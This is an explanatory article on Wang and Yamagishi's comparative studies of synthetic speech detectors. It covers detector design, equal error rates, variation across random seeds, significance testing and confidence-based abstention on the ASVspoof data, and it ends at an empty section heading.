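# Wang and Yamagishi's comparative studies of synthetic speech detectors

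## How synthetic speech detectors work and how they are tested

Synthetic speech detection means distinguishing recordings of real people from computer-generated speech. Most such speech comes from text-to-speech, which turns written text into a voice, or voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like someone else's. Both can imitate a particular person, given some recordings of that person.

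The classic target of synthetic speech attacks is telephone banking, where some services confirm a caller's identity with automatic speaker verification, software that scores how closely the caller's voice matches the account holder's and accepts the caller if the score is high enough. Wang and Yamagishi (2022), in *A Practical Guide to Logical Access Voice Presentation Attack Detection*, trace the weakness back to at least 2012, when a text-to-speech system adapted to its victims' voices got past speaker verification more than 80% of the time. The guide also describes two later systems, the text-to-speech system A10 and the voice conversion system A15, whose output a modern verification system scored as closer to the victim than the victim's real speech.

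Human listeners cannot reliably replace automatic detectors. Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues (2019), in *ASVspoof 2019*, ran crowd-sourced listening tests on a large collection of synthetic speech. The quality varied considerably, but listeners could not tell the best of it from real recordings.

A synthetic speech detector is a model that scores how likely a recording is to be real human speech, regardless of whose voice it is. Research papers call the detector a spoofing countermeasure (CM), real speech bona fide, and computer-made speech spoofed. An attack is one particular text-to-speech or voice conversion system, and a trial is one recording that the detector has to judge. Wang and Yamagishi's studies concern logical access, where the attacker feeds a synthetic signal straight into the phone line or internet connection without using a microphone. Playing a recording to a microphone is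 a separate problem, called physical access. A detector could also look for signs of life, such as the pop of breath on a microphone, but that usually takes special hardware, so most researchers look for artifacts that speech generators leave in the sound.

Xin Wang and Junichi Yamagishi study synthetic speech detection at the National Institute of Informatics (NII) in Tokyo, and both helped build the public data that much of the field uses to test detectors. *A Comparative Study on Recent Neural Spoofing Countermeasures for Synthetic Speech Detection* (2021), presented at the Interspeech 2021 conference, compares network designs and training methods. *Estimating the Confidence of Speech Spoofing Countermeasure* (2022), written for the signal-processing conference ICASSP 2022, examines when a detector should decline to decide. In *Investigating self-supervised front ends for speech spoofing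 countermeasures* (2021), written for the Odyssey 2022 workshop, they tested large networks pre-trained on ordinary speech. *Investigating Active-Learning-Based Training Data Selection for Speech Spoofing Countermeasure* (2022), written for the SLT 2022 workshop, examines how to choose extra training data.

### From waveform to decision

At the usual rate of 16,000 samples per second, a four-second recording is a list of 64,000 numbers. The detector's front end turns this list into a sequence of features, and its back end turns the features into a single score.

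The standard front end in these studies computes linear frequency cepstral coefficients (LFCC), a fixed recipe with nothing to train. It works on short overlapping slices, or frames, each 20 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds after the one before, so four seconds of sound yields about 400 of them. For each frame the recipe runs as follows:

1. A Fourier transform measures how much energy the frame has at each frequency.
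2. A bank of 20 filters, evenly spaced along the frequency axis, adds up the energy in 20 bands.
3. The logarithm of each band's energy goes through a discrete cosine transform, which re-expresses the 20 values as 20 coefficients describing the overall shape of the spectrum.
4. The change in each coefficient between neighbouring frames, and the change in that change, supply another 40 numbers.

The result is 60 numbers per frame. Wang and Yamagishi also replace the first coefficient with the frame's log energy in their comparative study. "Linear" refers to the even spacing of the filters. The mel-frequency coefficients common in other speech software use filters packed more closely at low frequencies, where human hearing is most discriminating, so they describe high frequencies more coarsely.

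A front end can also be a neural network, which draws on a longer stretch of sound than one frame and its neighbours but has to be trained. Training with labelled examples of spoofed speech requires many of them, and Wang and Yamagishi note in the front-end study that producing such speech is laborious and technically demanding. Self-supervised networks avoid this problem by training on unlabelled human speech.

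The back end must produce one number for each recording, whatever its length. In the design that recurs through the studies, a convolutional network first processes the LFCC sequence much as it would an image. Two recurrent layers then pass information forwards and backwards along the recording, and the back end averages the result over time to produce a single vector, *h*, of fixed size.

A last layer computes two weighted sums of the entries of *h*, each with a constant added. These are the logits: *l*₁, the raw output for bona fide, and *l*₂, the raw output for spoofed. They can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function converts them into two probabilities that add up to one:

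P(bona fide) = exp(*l*₁) / (exp(*l*₁) + exp(*l*₂))

If *l*₁ is 2 and *l*₂ is −1, the probability of bona fide is about 0.95. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct label, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss. For this recording, the loss would be about 0.05 if the speech was bona fide and about 3.05 if it was spoofed.

Logits of 5 and 2 would also give 0.95, because the softmax uses only the difference between the logits and discards their overall size. *Estimating the confidence of speech spoofing countermeasure* can therefore use the difference *l*₁ − *l*₂, here 3, as the detector's score without computing the probability. The difference and the probability always rise and fall together, so they rank any set of recordings in the same order.

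Finally, the detector compares the score with a threshold. It accepts the recording as bona fide if the score is at or above the threshold and rejects it as spoofed otherwise. The network does not determine where the threshold should be. A bank worried about fraud might set it high and accept that it will turn away some real customers, while a service that prioritizes convenience would set it lower.

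### The test data

Most of the results come from a series of public competitions called ASVspoof, in which the organisers give every team the same recordings and score the teams' detectors against the true labels. The logical access part of the 2019 edition supplies the basic training and test sets. Wang and colleagues built it from VCTK, a collection of English speech by 107 people recorded in a chamber with very little echo, and divided the speakers so that nobody appears in more than one set.

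| Part of the 2019 logical access data | Speakers | Bona fide trials | Spoofed trials | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 20 | 2,580 | 22,800 | 6 |
| Development | 20 | 2,548 | 22,296 | the same 6 |
| Evaluation | 67 | 7,355 | 63,882 | 13 (A07 to A19) |

The thirteen evaluation attacks contribute 4,914 trials each. Two of them, A16 and A19, use exactly the same algorithms as two of the training attacks. The other eleven are unseen, meaning they produced none of the training data. In the front-end study, Wang and Yamagishi class four of these (A07, A08, A09 and A17) as partially known because they resemble attacks in the training set, which leaves seven unknown. In the confidence study, they count A08 and A09 as known, along with A16 and A19, which leaves nine. "Unknown attack" can therefore cover eleven, nine or seven systems depending on the paper, which matters when comparing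 results.

The organisers kept the details of the attacks secret during the competition and released them afterwards, along with the labels. The release was useful for research but weakened the test. *Estimating the confidence of speech spoofing countermeasure* warns in a footnote that researchers who try many designs and keep those that score well can unintentionally fit their detectors to the evaluation set, even if they never train on it.

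The 2021 edition had harder tests but no new training data. *ASVspoof 2021* (2021) describes a logical access set with the same thirteen attacks and 48 of the same speakers, but with nearly all the speech sent through real telephone and internet-calling systems. These systems encode the sound with various codecs, some of which keep only half the original frequency range. This may remove faint high-frequency artifacts that a detector relies on.

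A second 2021 set, for deepfakes, imitates audio posted online. The organisers put the recordings through compression formats such as mp3, m4a and ogg, added speech from sources other than VCTK, and included more than 100 attacks. This makes it the better test of unseen attacks, although a poor result could come from the compression or the unfamiliar recordings as much as from the attacks. Teams could practise on a subset of the trials for six weeks, with up to three submissions a day, and the error rate on the deepfake task fell from 11.6% to 0.10%. On the remaining trials it was 15.6%. A gap that large is a good reason to distrust error rates reached by repeated attempts on the same data, although the remaining trials may simply have been harder.

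The WaveFake dataset (Frank and Schönherr, 2021) contains ten sets of synthetic samples from six network architectures, including WaveGlow, MelGAN and HiFi-GAN. The samples are based on real speech from LJSpeech, an English collection, and JSUT, a Japanese one. *SpecRNet* (2022) lists 104,885 fake samples and 13,100 real ones in its WaveFake benchmark. Frank and Schönherr found that the architectures leave slightly different traces, particularly at higher frequencies, which gives some support to using a front end like LFCC that keeps detail in that range.

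The 2019 data are dated, since speech generators have improved a great deal, but they are still used. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) uses them as its primary training corpus and also trains some models on the successor, ASVspoof 5, which covers 32 attack algorithms in all.

### Equal error rate and what it hides

A detector can make a false rejection, marking a real recording as spoofed, or a false acceptance, marking a spoofed recording as real. Raising the threshold for accepting a recording as real produces more false rejections and fewer false acceptances. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the share of real speech rejected equals the share of spoofed speech accepted. A lower EER is better.

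An EER of 2% on the 2019 evaluation set means that the detector misjudges about 147 of the 7,355 real trials and about 1,278 of the 63,882 spoofed ones. The best EER in Wang and Yamagishi's comparative study was 1.92%, but the same design had an EER as high as 3.10% when they changed only the random seed that sets the network's starting weights.

The EER is convenient because it sums up a detector in one number without requiring anyone to choose a threshold first. But it leaves out things that matter in practice, especially how common fakes are. Spoofed trials outnumber real ones by almost nine to one in the evaluation set, whereas most calls to a bank are genuine. Suppose that 100 calls out of 100,000 are fake and that, at a single threshold, the detector misses 2% of the fakes and flags 2% of the genuine calls. It catches 98 fakes but also flags about 1,998 of the 99,900 genuine callers,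 so fewer than one in twenty of its alarms is a real attack. Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues (2020), in *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification*, make a similar point with a bank that expects 99% of its requests to come from genuine customers, where turning customers away could cost more than the fraud.

Another difficulty is that finding the threshold where the two error rates meet requires the true labels of the test recordings, which a detector in use does not have. Its threshold has to come from other data, where scores may run higher or lower. *When Spoof Detectors Travel* (2026), for example, uses a test corpus that covers 66 languages but contains only spoofed speech, so an EER cannot be computed. The paper instead takes its threshold from other benchmarks and counts how much of the spoofed speech falls below it. It does not measure how many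 real speakers of those languages the same threshold would reject.

A low EER over all attacks can also hide a much higher EER on one of them, which an attacker could exploit. The LFCC detector in Wang and Yamagishi's front-end study had an overall EER of around 3% on the 2019 evaluation set. Its EER on individual attacks, averaged over three training runs, ranged from 0.02% for A09 to 14.49% for A17.

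A bank needs speaker verification as well as a spoofing detector, because it still has to reject ordinary impostors. The verification system in *ASVspoof 2021* had an EER of 7.62% on bona fide speech in the telephone test and 38.50% under spoofing, so it relies heavily on the detector to stop spoofed speech first. Kinnunen and colleagues developed the tandem detection cost function (t-DCF) to score the two systems together, weighting each kind of error by its cost and by how often the situation is likely to arise. The comparative study reports both t-DCF and EER, while the front-end study reports only EER.

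## Choosing a detector design and telling whether it beats another

In their comparative study, Wang and Yamagishi combined three front ends, three networks and four loss functions in every possible way, giving 36 detector designs. They trained and tested each design with six random seeds, for a total of 216 runs. Every run used the 2019 logical access training set without data augmentation, the common practice of adding noisy or otherwise altered copies of the recordings.

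### Front ends and recordings of different length

The first of the three front ends is the LFCC recipe. The second, the linear filter bank (LFB), keeps the energies of 60 evenly spaced frequency bands and leaves out the cosine transform and the changes between frames. The third, the spectrogram, has 257 values per frame, which a trainable layer compresses to 60. This layer starts with the same weights as the linear filter bank. Without it, the spectrogram detectors performed poorly, with EERs of 24% to 44% when combined with attention pooling.

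All three networks start with the same light convolutional neural network (LCNN), a design borrowed from face recognition. They differ in how they handle recordings of varying length, a problem that doesn't arise when images are all the same size.

The trim-and-pad network makes every recording 750 frames long, or about 7.5 seconds. It pads shorter recordings with zeros and keeps a random 7.5-second stretch of longer ones. This gives the convolutional output a fixed size, so the network can flatten it into a vector and pass it to a fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for each pair of input and output values. That layer holds 710,000 of the network's more than 860,000 parameters, and its size grows in proportion to the maximum recording length. Trimming also discards speech, although 98% of the recordings in this database fit within the limit.

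The other two networks accept recordings of any length and pool the frames. If the network produces vectors *v*₁ to *v*ₘ for the successive frames, the pooled vector is

*h* = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*v*ₘ

With attention pooling, a small trained component computes the weights, so the detector can emphasise the moments that reveal a fake. This network has about 190,000 parameters. The remaining network, the recurrent design described earlier, has about 290,000. It has two recurrent layers of a type called bidirectional LSTM, and its average gives every frame the same weight, 1/*m*. Wang and Yamagishi added the LSTM layers because a convolution only covers a fixed neighbourhood around each frame, whereas the output of a bidirectional LSTM at any frame depends on the whole recording.

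Wang and Yamagishi also found that removing the LSTM layers made the detector worse, while adding attention on top of them made little difference (EERs of 2.08% to 3.52% across six runs, against 1.92% to 3.10% with plain averaging). They did not test another common approach, which cuts the recording into fixed-size chunks and averages the chunks' scores, because searching for good chunk settings would have taken too much computation.

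### Four loss functions

The simplest of the four losses is cross-entropy, the negative log probability described earlier. The paper calls it "sigmoid", after the function that the softmax becomes when there are only two classes.

The other three losses depend on the direction of the pooled vector but not its length. The network passes the vector through an extra layer and compares the result with two trained vectors, one for bona fide speech and one for spoofed speech. This gives two cosines, *a* for bona fide and *b* for spoofed, each between −1 and 1, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way.

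Additive-margin softmax (AM-softmax) makes the training task harder. It subtracts a margin from the cosine of the correct class before computing the probabilities, so the network has to separate the classes by more. Wang and Yamagishi used a margin of 0.9 and multiplied the results by 20. Suppose a bona fide recording has cosines of *a* = 0.7 for the bona fide class and *b* = 0.1 for the spoofed class. Without the margin, the logits would be 14 and 2, and the loss would be almost zero. With it, they are 20 × (0.7 − 0.9) = −4 and 20 × 0.1 = 2, which gives the correct class a probability of only 0.0025 and a loss of about 6. One-class softmax (OC-softmax) uses a different margin for each class, here 0.9 for bona fide speech and 0.2 for spoofed speech. Both methods require choosing the scale and the margins. Wang and Yamagishi took the best settings reported in earlier papers, which may not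 be the best for their own networks.

Their new loss has nothing to choose. It is the squared distance between the two cosines and their ideal values, averaged over the training recordings:

- for a bona fide recording, (*a* − 1)² + *b*²
- for a spoofed recording, *a*² + (*b* − 1)²

For the same recording with cosines of 0.7 and 0.1, the loss is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. When the detector is in use, its score is *a*, here 0.7. Wang and Yamagishi call the loss "MSE for P2SGrad" (mean squared error for the probability-to-similarity gradient). Face recognition researchers had defined that gradient to specify how the weights should move during training, but they had not written down a loss. The squared error produces the same gradient.

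### Results of the 216 runs

The best run, which used LFCC, the LSTM network and the P2SGrad loss, had an EER of 1.92%. Wang and Yamagishi believed this was the lowest on this database at the time for a single detector without data augmentation. The table gives the lowest and highest EER for each LFCC design, with the average of the six runs in brackets.

| Network, with LFCC | AM-softmax | OC-softmax | Sigmoid | P2SGrad |
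|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trim and pad | 3.04–7.06% (4.85) | 2.93–4.00% (3.27) | 2.54–3.47% (2.92) | 2.31–3.11% (2.71) |
| Attention pooling | 2.99–3.92% (3.54) | 2.91–3.71% (3.33) | 3.18–4.12% (3.40) | 2.72–3.30% (3.00) |
| LSTM and average pooling | 2.46–3.86% (3.22) | 2.23–4.64% (3.03) | 2.67–3.53% (3.20) | 1.92–3.10% (2.44) |

EERs often vary more between runs of the same design than between designs, so a researcher who trained each design once could have ranked them in almost any order. The winning design's worst run had an EER of 3.10%, higher than the best run of every other design in the table except the sigmoid detector with attention pooling. The trim-and-pad network with AM-softmax was the least stable, and its EER more than doubled between its best and worst seeds.

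A new method can look like an improvement just because the baseline had an unlucky seed. The trim-and-pad network with LFCC was already a common baseline, and with the sigmoid loss and a lucky seed it reached 2.54%, better than many other studies had reported for it.

The choice of front end had the clearest effect. Averaged over all networks, losses and seeds, the EER was 3.24% for LFCC, 4.74% for the spectrogram and 6.96% for the linear filter bank. The evidence for the P2SGrad loss is also fairly good, though less general. It had the lowest average EER in six of the nine combinations of front end and network, including all three with LFCC. With the spectrogram and attention pooling, however, it averaged 5.68%, compared with 4.81% for the plain sigmoid. With LFCC, the elaborate margin losses brought little or no benefit over the sigmoid.

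Pooling greatly reduces the number of network parameters without consistently lowering accuracy. It does not always improve accuracy, since trim-and-pad beat attention pooling with two of the four loss functions in the table and tied or narrowly beat it with a third.

A17 was the hardest attack for these detectors. Wang and colleagues describe it as a voice conversion system built on the same kind of network as the training attack A05. But A05 generates its sound with a vocoder, while A17 filters the waveform of a real human recording, which probably leaves fewer of the artifacts that a detector learns from A05. A17's difficulty shows that a new attack can be hard to detect even when it resembles a training attack.

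### Averaging the scores of several detectors

Averaging the scores of all six networks is one way to deal with the differences between runs, but it did not consistently help when Wang and Yamagishi tried it with the LFCC and LSTM design. The average reached 2.216% with the sigmoid loss, better than any of the six runs, but 2.828% with P2SGrad, worse than five of the six. They call the gain trivial and suggest that networks of the same design make similar mistakes because they look for similar patterns. Their breakdown by attack supports this, since runs of one design tended to struggle with the same attacks.

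Averaging across front ends worked much better. A combination of LFCC, linear filter bank and spectrogram detectors, all with the LSTM network and sigmoid loss, had an EER of 1.074%. The linear filter bank detector was poor on its own, at 7.04% to 9.84%, so even a weak detector can help if its errors differ from the others'. Combining different losses gave 2.83%, as did combining different networks. If there is enough computing power to run three detectors, varying the front end looks like the best choice, although these are single results on the same evaluation set.

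### Testing whether a difference is real

Even a perfectly repeatable detector would get a slightly different EER on a different sample of recordings. To allow for this, Wang and Yamagishi use a test from Bengio and Mariéthoz (2004), in *A Statistical Significance Test for Person Authentication*. An error rate *E* measured on *n* independent trials has a variance of *E*(1 − *E*)/*n*, just like the share of heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin. The EER combines an error rate on *B* bona fide trials with one on *S* spoofed trials. For two detectors with EERs *E*₁ and *E*₂, this leads to

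z = 2|*E*₁ − *E*₂| / √( [*E*₁(1 − *E*₁) + *E*₂(1 − *E*₂)] × (1/*B* + 1/*S*) )

The best and worst runs of the winning design, 1.92% and 3.10%, give a numerator of 2 × 0.0118 = 0.0236. In the denominator, the square brackets come to 0.0489 and the term for 7,355 bona fide and 63,882 spoofed trials comes to 0.000152. The square root of their product is about 0.0027, so z is about 8.7. In a single test at the usual 5% level, any z above 1.96 counts as significant. The two best runs, 1.92% and 2.09%, give a z of only about 1.4.

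The bona fide trials account for about 90% of the variance because there are so few of them. Adding more fakes to the test set would hardly improve precision.

With 216 runs there are 23,220 possible pairs. If all the detectors were equally good, about 1,160 pairs would still pass a 5% test by chance. Wang and Yamagishi therefore apply the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which works as follows:

1. Convert each z into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the two detectors were equally good.
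2. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value that is too large, and treat that comparison and all the remaining ones as not significant.

This keeps the chance of any false positive in the whole set at or below 5%. If *m* is 23,220, the strictest threshold corresponds to a z of about 4.7. The difference between 1.92% and 3.10% still easily exceeds this threshold, so Wang and Yamagishi can say that changing the seed alone may produce a statistically significant difference.

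That finding also limits what a designer can learn from the test. A significant z means that two particular trained networks differ, but the difference could come from their seeds. Treating each training run as one observation is a better way to compare designs. Wang and Yamagishi do not do this, but it can be done with their figures. With LFCC and the LSTM network, a standard t-test on the six EERs per loss finds a significant difference between P2SGrad and the sigmoid (t is about 3.5, and the threshold is about 2.2). It finds no significant difference between the LSTM network and trim-and-pad when both use P2SGrad (t is about 1.2). So the evidence for the new loss is stronger than the evidence for the winning network, at least with this front end.

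Selection also makes the headline figure of 1.92% look better, because it is the lowest of 216 results on the evaluation set. Picking it is a mild form of tuning to a public test. Someone who trained the same design again should expect a result closer to the six-run average of 2.44%, and perhaps a little worse, since the design was also the one with the best results on that set.

The z-test assumes independent trials, but the 7,355 bona fide trials come from only 67 speakers and the spoofed ones from 13 attacks. If a detector has trouble with one person's voice, it may get dozens of that person's recordings wrong. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, estimated the uncertainty on the same evaluation set by repeatedly drawing speakers at random, with all their recordings, and recalculating the EER. For a detector with an EER of 1.61%, the 95% interval ran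 from 1.27% to 1.95%. The independent-trials formula would give about 1.46% to 1.76%, less than half as wide. Their detector is a different one, but similar widening would reduce the z of 8.7 to about 4. Across five seeds, that detector's EER had a standard deviation of 0.01 percentage points, so stable results across seeds do not guarantee a precise estimate. Resampling speakers keeps the same 13 attacks, so the interval does not cover the uncertainty about new attacks.

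Another problem works in the opposite direction. The formula treats the two detectors' results as independent, although both detectors judge the same recordings. Bengio and Mariéthoz point this out and give an alternative, a paired test that counts only the trials on which the detectors disagree. If the 2.09% run made every mistake that the 1.92% run made, plus a few more, this test would give a z of about 6.7 instead of 1.4. The two EERs are not enough to tell which value is closer to the truth, because the paired test needs both detectors' decisions on every trial. Wang and Yamagishi released their code and trained models, so other researchers could run the paired test.

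Significance tests don't show whether a detector does better because it recognises synthetic speech or because it uses some other difference between the recordings. In the 2019 data, real recordings have much longer silences at the start and end than spoofed ones. Elabid and Arar found that a simple classifier given only the lengths of these silences had an EER of 18.82%. When they trained detectors on the original recordings and trimmed the silence only from the test recordings, the EER rose by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points. Wang and Yamagishi did not remove silence, so some of the differences in performance between their 36 designs may reflect how well each one detects it, and the ranking could change on trimmed recordings.

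### Repeated runs and significance tests since 2021

Only some researchers have followed the advice to repeat runs. *Bridging the Spoof Gap* (2023) cites the seed finding and averages its best results over three seeds. It also mentions another team's baseline whose EER ranged from 1.19% to 2.06% depending on the seed. *GLAD* (2026) still describes single-seed results as common in ASVspoof studies. Its own detector was stable over three seeds, but a single run would be almost no guide to the performance of a rival called WaveSP, which had a standard deviation of 10.12 percentage points on the 2021 deepfake set and 18.24 on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake recordings of public figures.

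In *Collapse, Not Invariance*, Lysikova, Borodin and colleagues (2026) found that changing the random seed generally changed a detector's EER more than changing its training objective did. They trained a detector called AASIST3 with plain cross-entropy and seven modified objectives, using three seeds for each, and averaged the EER over five test collections. With one seed, a modified objective had an EER of 30.7% against 34.9% for cross-entropy. With another seed, the same objective reached 57.5%, the worst of all 24 runs. The modification had so little weight in training that the two objectives were nearly identical, so the apparent improvement was almost certainly luck. No modified objective beat cross-entropy with all three seeds. These detectors trained for only four epochs and had very high error rates, so better-trained systems may vary less.

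Controlled comparisons with repeated runs can still find useful differences. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Attention Design Choices Matter*, changed one component of a detector at a time and trained each version with five seeds. One change, a trainable setting for how sharply the network focuses its attention, reduced the average EER over five test sets from 10.72% to 8.99%, with standard deviations of 1.24 and 1.11. Another change alone reduced it to 9.62%, but combining the two raised it to 13.46%, with a standard deviation of 5.19. A designer cannot assume that two improvements add up, which is a good argument for testing combinations as Wang and Yamagishi did. On the 2019 evaluation set, the original detector and the version with the trainable setting both averaged 0.63%, so testing on that set alone would have shown no difference in average EER.

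Significance testing has also changed. A 2022 follow-up on training data, *Spoofed training data for speech spoofing countermeasure can be efficiently created using neural vocoders*, keeps the Holm-Bonferroni correction but tests EERs averaged over several runs, so a single lucky seed matters less. *From Scores to Evidence* (2026) addresses both of the z-test's independence problems by comparing detectors on the same resampled trials and repeating its main EER comparisons with speaker resampling. *What You Train Is What You Get* (2026), a study of gender bias in detectors, corrects for 288 tests per metric with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. This procedure misses fewer real differences than Holm-Bonferroni but lets more false ones through. The study's resampling still treats the error counts as independent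 and does not account for several recordings coming from the same speaker.

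## Letting a detector decline to decide

Every detector in the comparative study must classify each recording as real or fake, even one unlike anything in its training data. In *Estimating the confidence of speech spoofing countermeasure*, Wang and Yamagishi add a third option, abstention, which leaves the recording to another detector or a human expert. This is useful where mistaking real speech for fake and mistaking fake speech for real are both serious errors.

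A detector that can abstain produces a confidence score, *c*, for each recording as well as the usual detection score. If *c* is below an abstention threshold, the detector gives no verdict. Otherwise, it compares the detection score with the decision threshold. Raising the abstention threshold leaves more recordings for someone else to judge, ideally with fewer errors on the rest.

The base detector is the LFCC and LSTM design from the comparative study, with either the plain softmax or the additive-margin softmax. All results are averages over three training runs.

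### Five ways to estimate confidence

The simplest confidence score is the maximum softmax probability, the larger of the detector's two class probabilities. It needs no extra training, but neural networks are often overconfident, giving probabilities near 1 to inputs that they misclassify.

The energy score also works with a detector that is already trained. It uses the two logits directly:

*c* = log(exp(*l*₁) + exp(*l*₂))

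Suppose one recording has logits of 8 and −2 and another has logits of 4 and −6. Both differences are 10, so the softmax gives each recording a probability of about 0.99995 of being bona fide, but their energies are about 8 and 4. Earlier machine learning researchers argued that the energy reflects how probable the input is under the model, whatever its class, so familiar recordings should tend to have higher energies.

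The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a recording's pooled vector *h* lies from the training data. For each class *k*, meaning bona fide speech or one of the training attacks, it uses the average vector *μ*ₖ and the covariance matrix *Σ*ₖ, which describes how the class spreads out in each direction. The confidence score is the negative of the squared distance to the nearest class:

*c* = −minₖ (*h* − *μ*ₖ)ᵀ *Σ*ₖ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*ₖ)

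A deviation counts for more in a direction where the class varies little.

The confidence branch is a small network that reads *h* and outputs a value of *c* between 0 and 1. It trains together with the detector, which can get a hint about the right answer in exchange for a penalty. If the detector gives the correct label a probability *P*, the loss is

−log(*cP* + 1 − *c*) − *λ* log *c*

where *λ* sets the price of a hint. Take *λ* = 0.5 and a hard recording with *P* = 0.1. The loss is 2.30 at *c* = 1 but only 0.94 at *c* = 0.5, so low confidence pays. For an easy recording with *P* = 0.99, the same change raises the loss from 0.01 to 0.35. The branch therefore learns to output low values only for difficult recordings.

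The last estimator is a separate network with the same structure as the detector. It learns to distinguish known recordings, both real and spoofed, from recordings in other databases. Unlike the other four, it needs examples of unknown data for training.

### What abstention gains and costs

The first test set, E1, is the standard 2019 evaluation set. Its known trials are the 7,355 real recordings and the 19,656 spoofed ones from the four attacks that Wang and Yamagishi count as known. The other nine attacks supply 44,226 unknown trials. E2 keeps the known trials but replaces the unknown ones with 49,467 spoofed and 770 real recordings from the 2018 and 2020 Voice Conversion Challenges.

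For each estimator, Wang and Yamagishi set the abstention threshold so that 95% of the known trials scored above it, then recalculated the EER on all the remaining trials. They also reported the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen known trial has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen unknown one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level.

| Softmax and confidence score | EER on E1, before → after | AUROC on E1 | EER on E2, before → after | AUROC on E2 |
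|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, maximum probability | 3.33 → 3.43% | 0.78 | 5.55 → 2.82% | 0.70 |
| Plain, energy | 3.33 → 3.47% | 0.79 | 5.55 → 2.85% | 0.70 |
| Plain, Mahalanobis distance | 3.33 → 3.28% | 0.55 | 5.55 → 4.14% | 0.63 |
| Plain, confidence branch | 3.60 → 4.07% | 0.76 | 6.39 → 4.95% | 0.72 |
| Margin, maximum probability | 4.64% → not computable | 0.51 | 5.50% → not computable | 0.51 |
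| Margin, energy | 4.64 → 4.25% | 0.65 | 5.50 → 3.52% | 0.62 |
| Margin, confidence branch | 3.72 → 3.98% | 0.75 | 6.05 → 5.50% | 0.72 |

Abstention with the plain softmax and the energy score nearly halved the EER on E2 but slightly raised it on E1. Wang and Yamagishi suggest that the cause is unintentional tuning to public test data, a problem they warn about. If the design already suits the attacks in E1, the detector gains little by declining to judge them. Their explanation is plausible because the base design came from a comparison on the same evaluation set.

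But all the real speech in E1 counts as known, whereas E2 includes real speech from outside databases, and the energy score gave these recordings lower confidence too. Some of the improvement may come from declining to judge unfamiliar real speech rather than from tuning. Testing E2 again without the 770 outside recordings would help separate the two explanations.

The improvement on E2 also requires the detector to abstain on roughly 15,000 of 77,248 trials, or 19%. The abstention threshold removes about 1,350 of the 27,011 known trials (5%) and about 13,700 of the 50,237 unknown trials (27%). Abstention removes many of the trials that the detector would get wrong, but about 73% of the unknown trials still pass as known, and they make up more than half of the trials that the detector goes on to judge. On E1, the detector abstains on about 14,100 trials without any benefit.

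A service that receives mostly familiar recordings would refer a smaller share of them. If all its traffic resembled the known trials, it would refer about one recording in twenty.

### Energy score or maximum probability

Wang and Yamagishi conclude that the energy score is a convenient choice for a detector that is already trained, with the confidence branch as another candidate. With the plain softmax, however, the maximum probability does just as well, reaching 2.82% on E2 against 2.85%. They noticed that the energy was highly correlated with the detection score, and a little algebra shows why. If *s* is the detection score *l*₁ − *l*₂, the energy is exactly

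*c* = (*l*₁ + *l*₂)/2 + log(exp(*s*/2) + exp(−*s*/2))

The second term depends only on the size of *s*, as the maximum probability does, so the only new quantity is the first term, the average of the logits. In the earlier example the averages are 3 and −1, which accounts for the whole difference between the energies of 8 and 4. But cross-entropy training depends only on the difference between the logits, so it doesn't directly train the network to make their average informative.

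*Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors* (2026) points out that entropy, margin and prediction confidence are also equivalent for a detector with a single probability output, because they depend only on how far the probability is from 0.5. All three rank recordings in the same order of uncertainty, so switching between them cannot improve the choice of which recordings to refer.

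The case for the energy score is stronger with the margin softmax, where the maximum probability performs close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.51 on both test sets. Wang and Yamagishi could not compute its error rates at the 95% setting. The logits here are cosines multiplied by a large scale, which was 20 in the comparative study. If the cosines are 1 and −1, the logits are 20 and −20, and the larger probability is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ below 1. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds that probability to exactly 1. Many trials probably tied at the maximum, which would leave no threshold that keeps 95% of the known ones. The energy score still reduced the EER on E2 from 5.50% to 3.52%.

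The confidence branch was slightly better than the energy score at separating known from unknown trials on E2, with an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.70 for the plain softmax. But it left a much higher EER after abstention, 4.95% against 2.85%, partly because training with the branch changes the detector, whose EER was already higher before abstention. The comparison also shows that recognising unfamiliar recordings differs from recognising likely errors, since a detector may classify a new attack correctly or misclassify a familiar one.

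### Adding unknown attacks to the training data

To try to improve the confidence scores, Wang and Yamagishi trained with some examples of unknown speech. They tried two additions to the 2019 training set. One had 2,000 spoofed and 250 real recordings associated with ESPnet, an open-source speech toolkit. The other had 7,525 spoofed and 100 real recordings from the Blizzard Challenge 2019, a text-to-speech competition. Neither overlaps with the unknown trials in E1 or E2.

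Adding the ESPnet or Blizzard data did not help. When Wang and Yamagishi retrained the detector to separate the energies of known and unknown recordings, its EER on E1 before abstention rose from 3.33% to 5.06% with the ESPnet data and 8.74% with the Blizzard data. On E2, it rose from 5.55% to 9.10% and 9.42%, respectively. Abstention lowered the E2 EERs only to 6.47% and 7.42%, compared with 2.85% without the extra data. With the ESPnet data, retraining even moved the confidence scores of unknown attacks in E1 closer to those of known trials.

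The separate known-or-unknown classifier did no better than chance overall. On E1, its AUROC was 0.35 with the ESPnet data and 0.42 with the Blizzard data, so it usually gave higher confidence to unknown trials than to known ones. On E2, the AUROCs were 0.34 and 0.55. Wang and Yamagishi think the added recordings were too different from both the original training set and the test attacks, so the classifier could separate the databases with a simple rule that did not carry over to new attacks. These results come from two small sets of added data and particular training methods, so they don't rule out that better-chosen data would help.

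### Uncertainty estimates in 2025 and 2026

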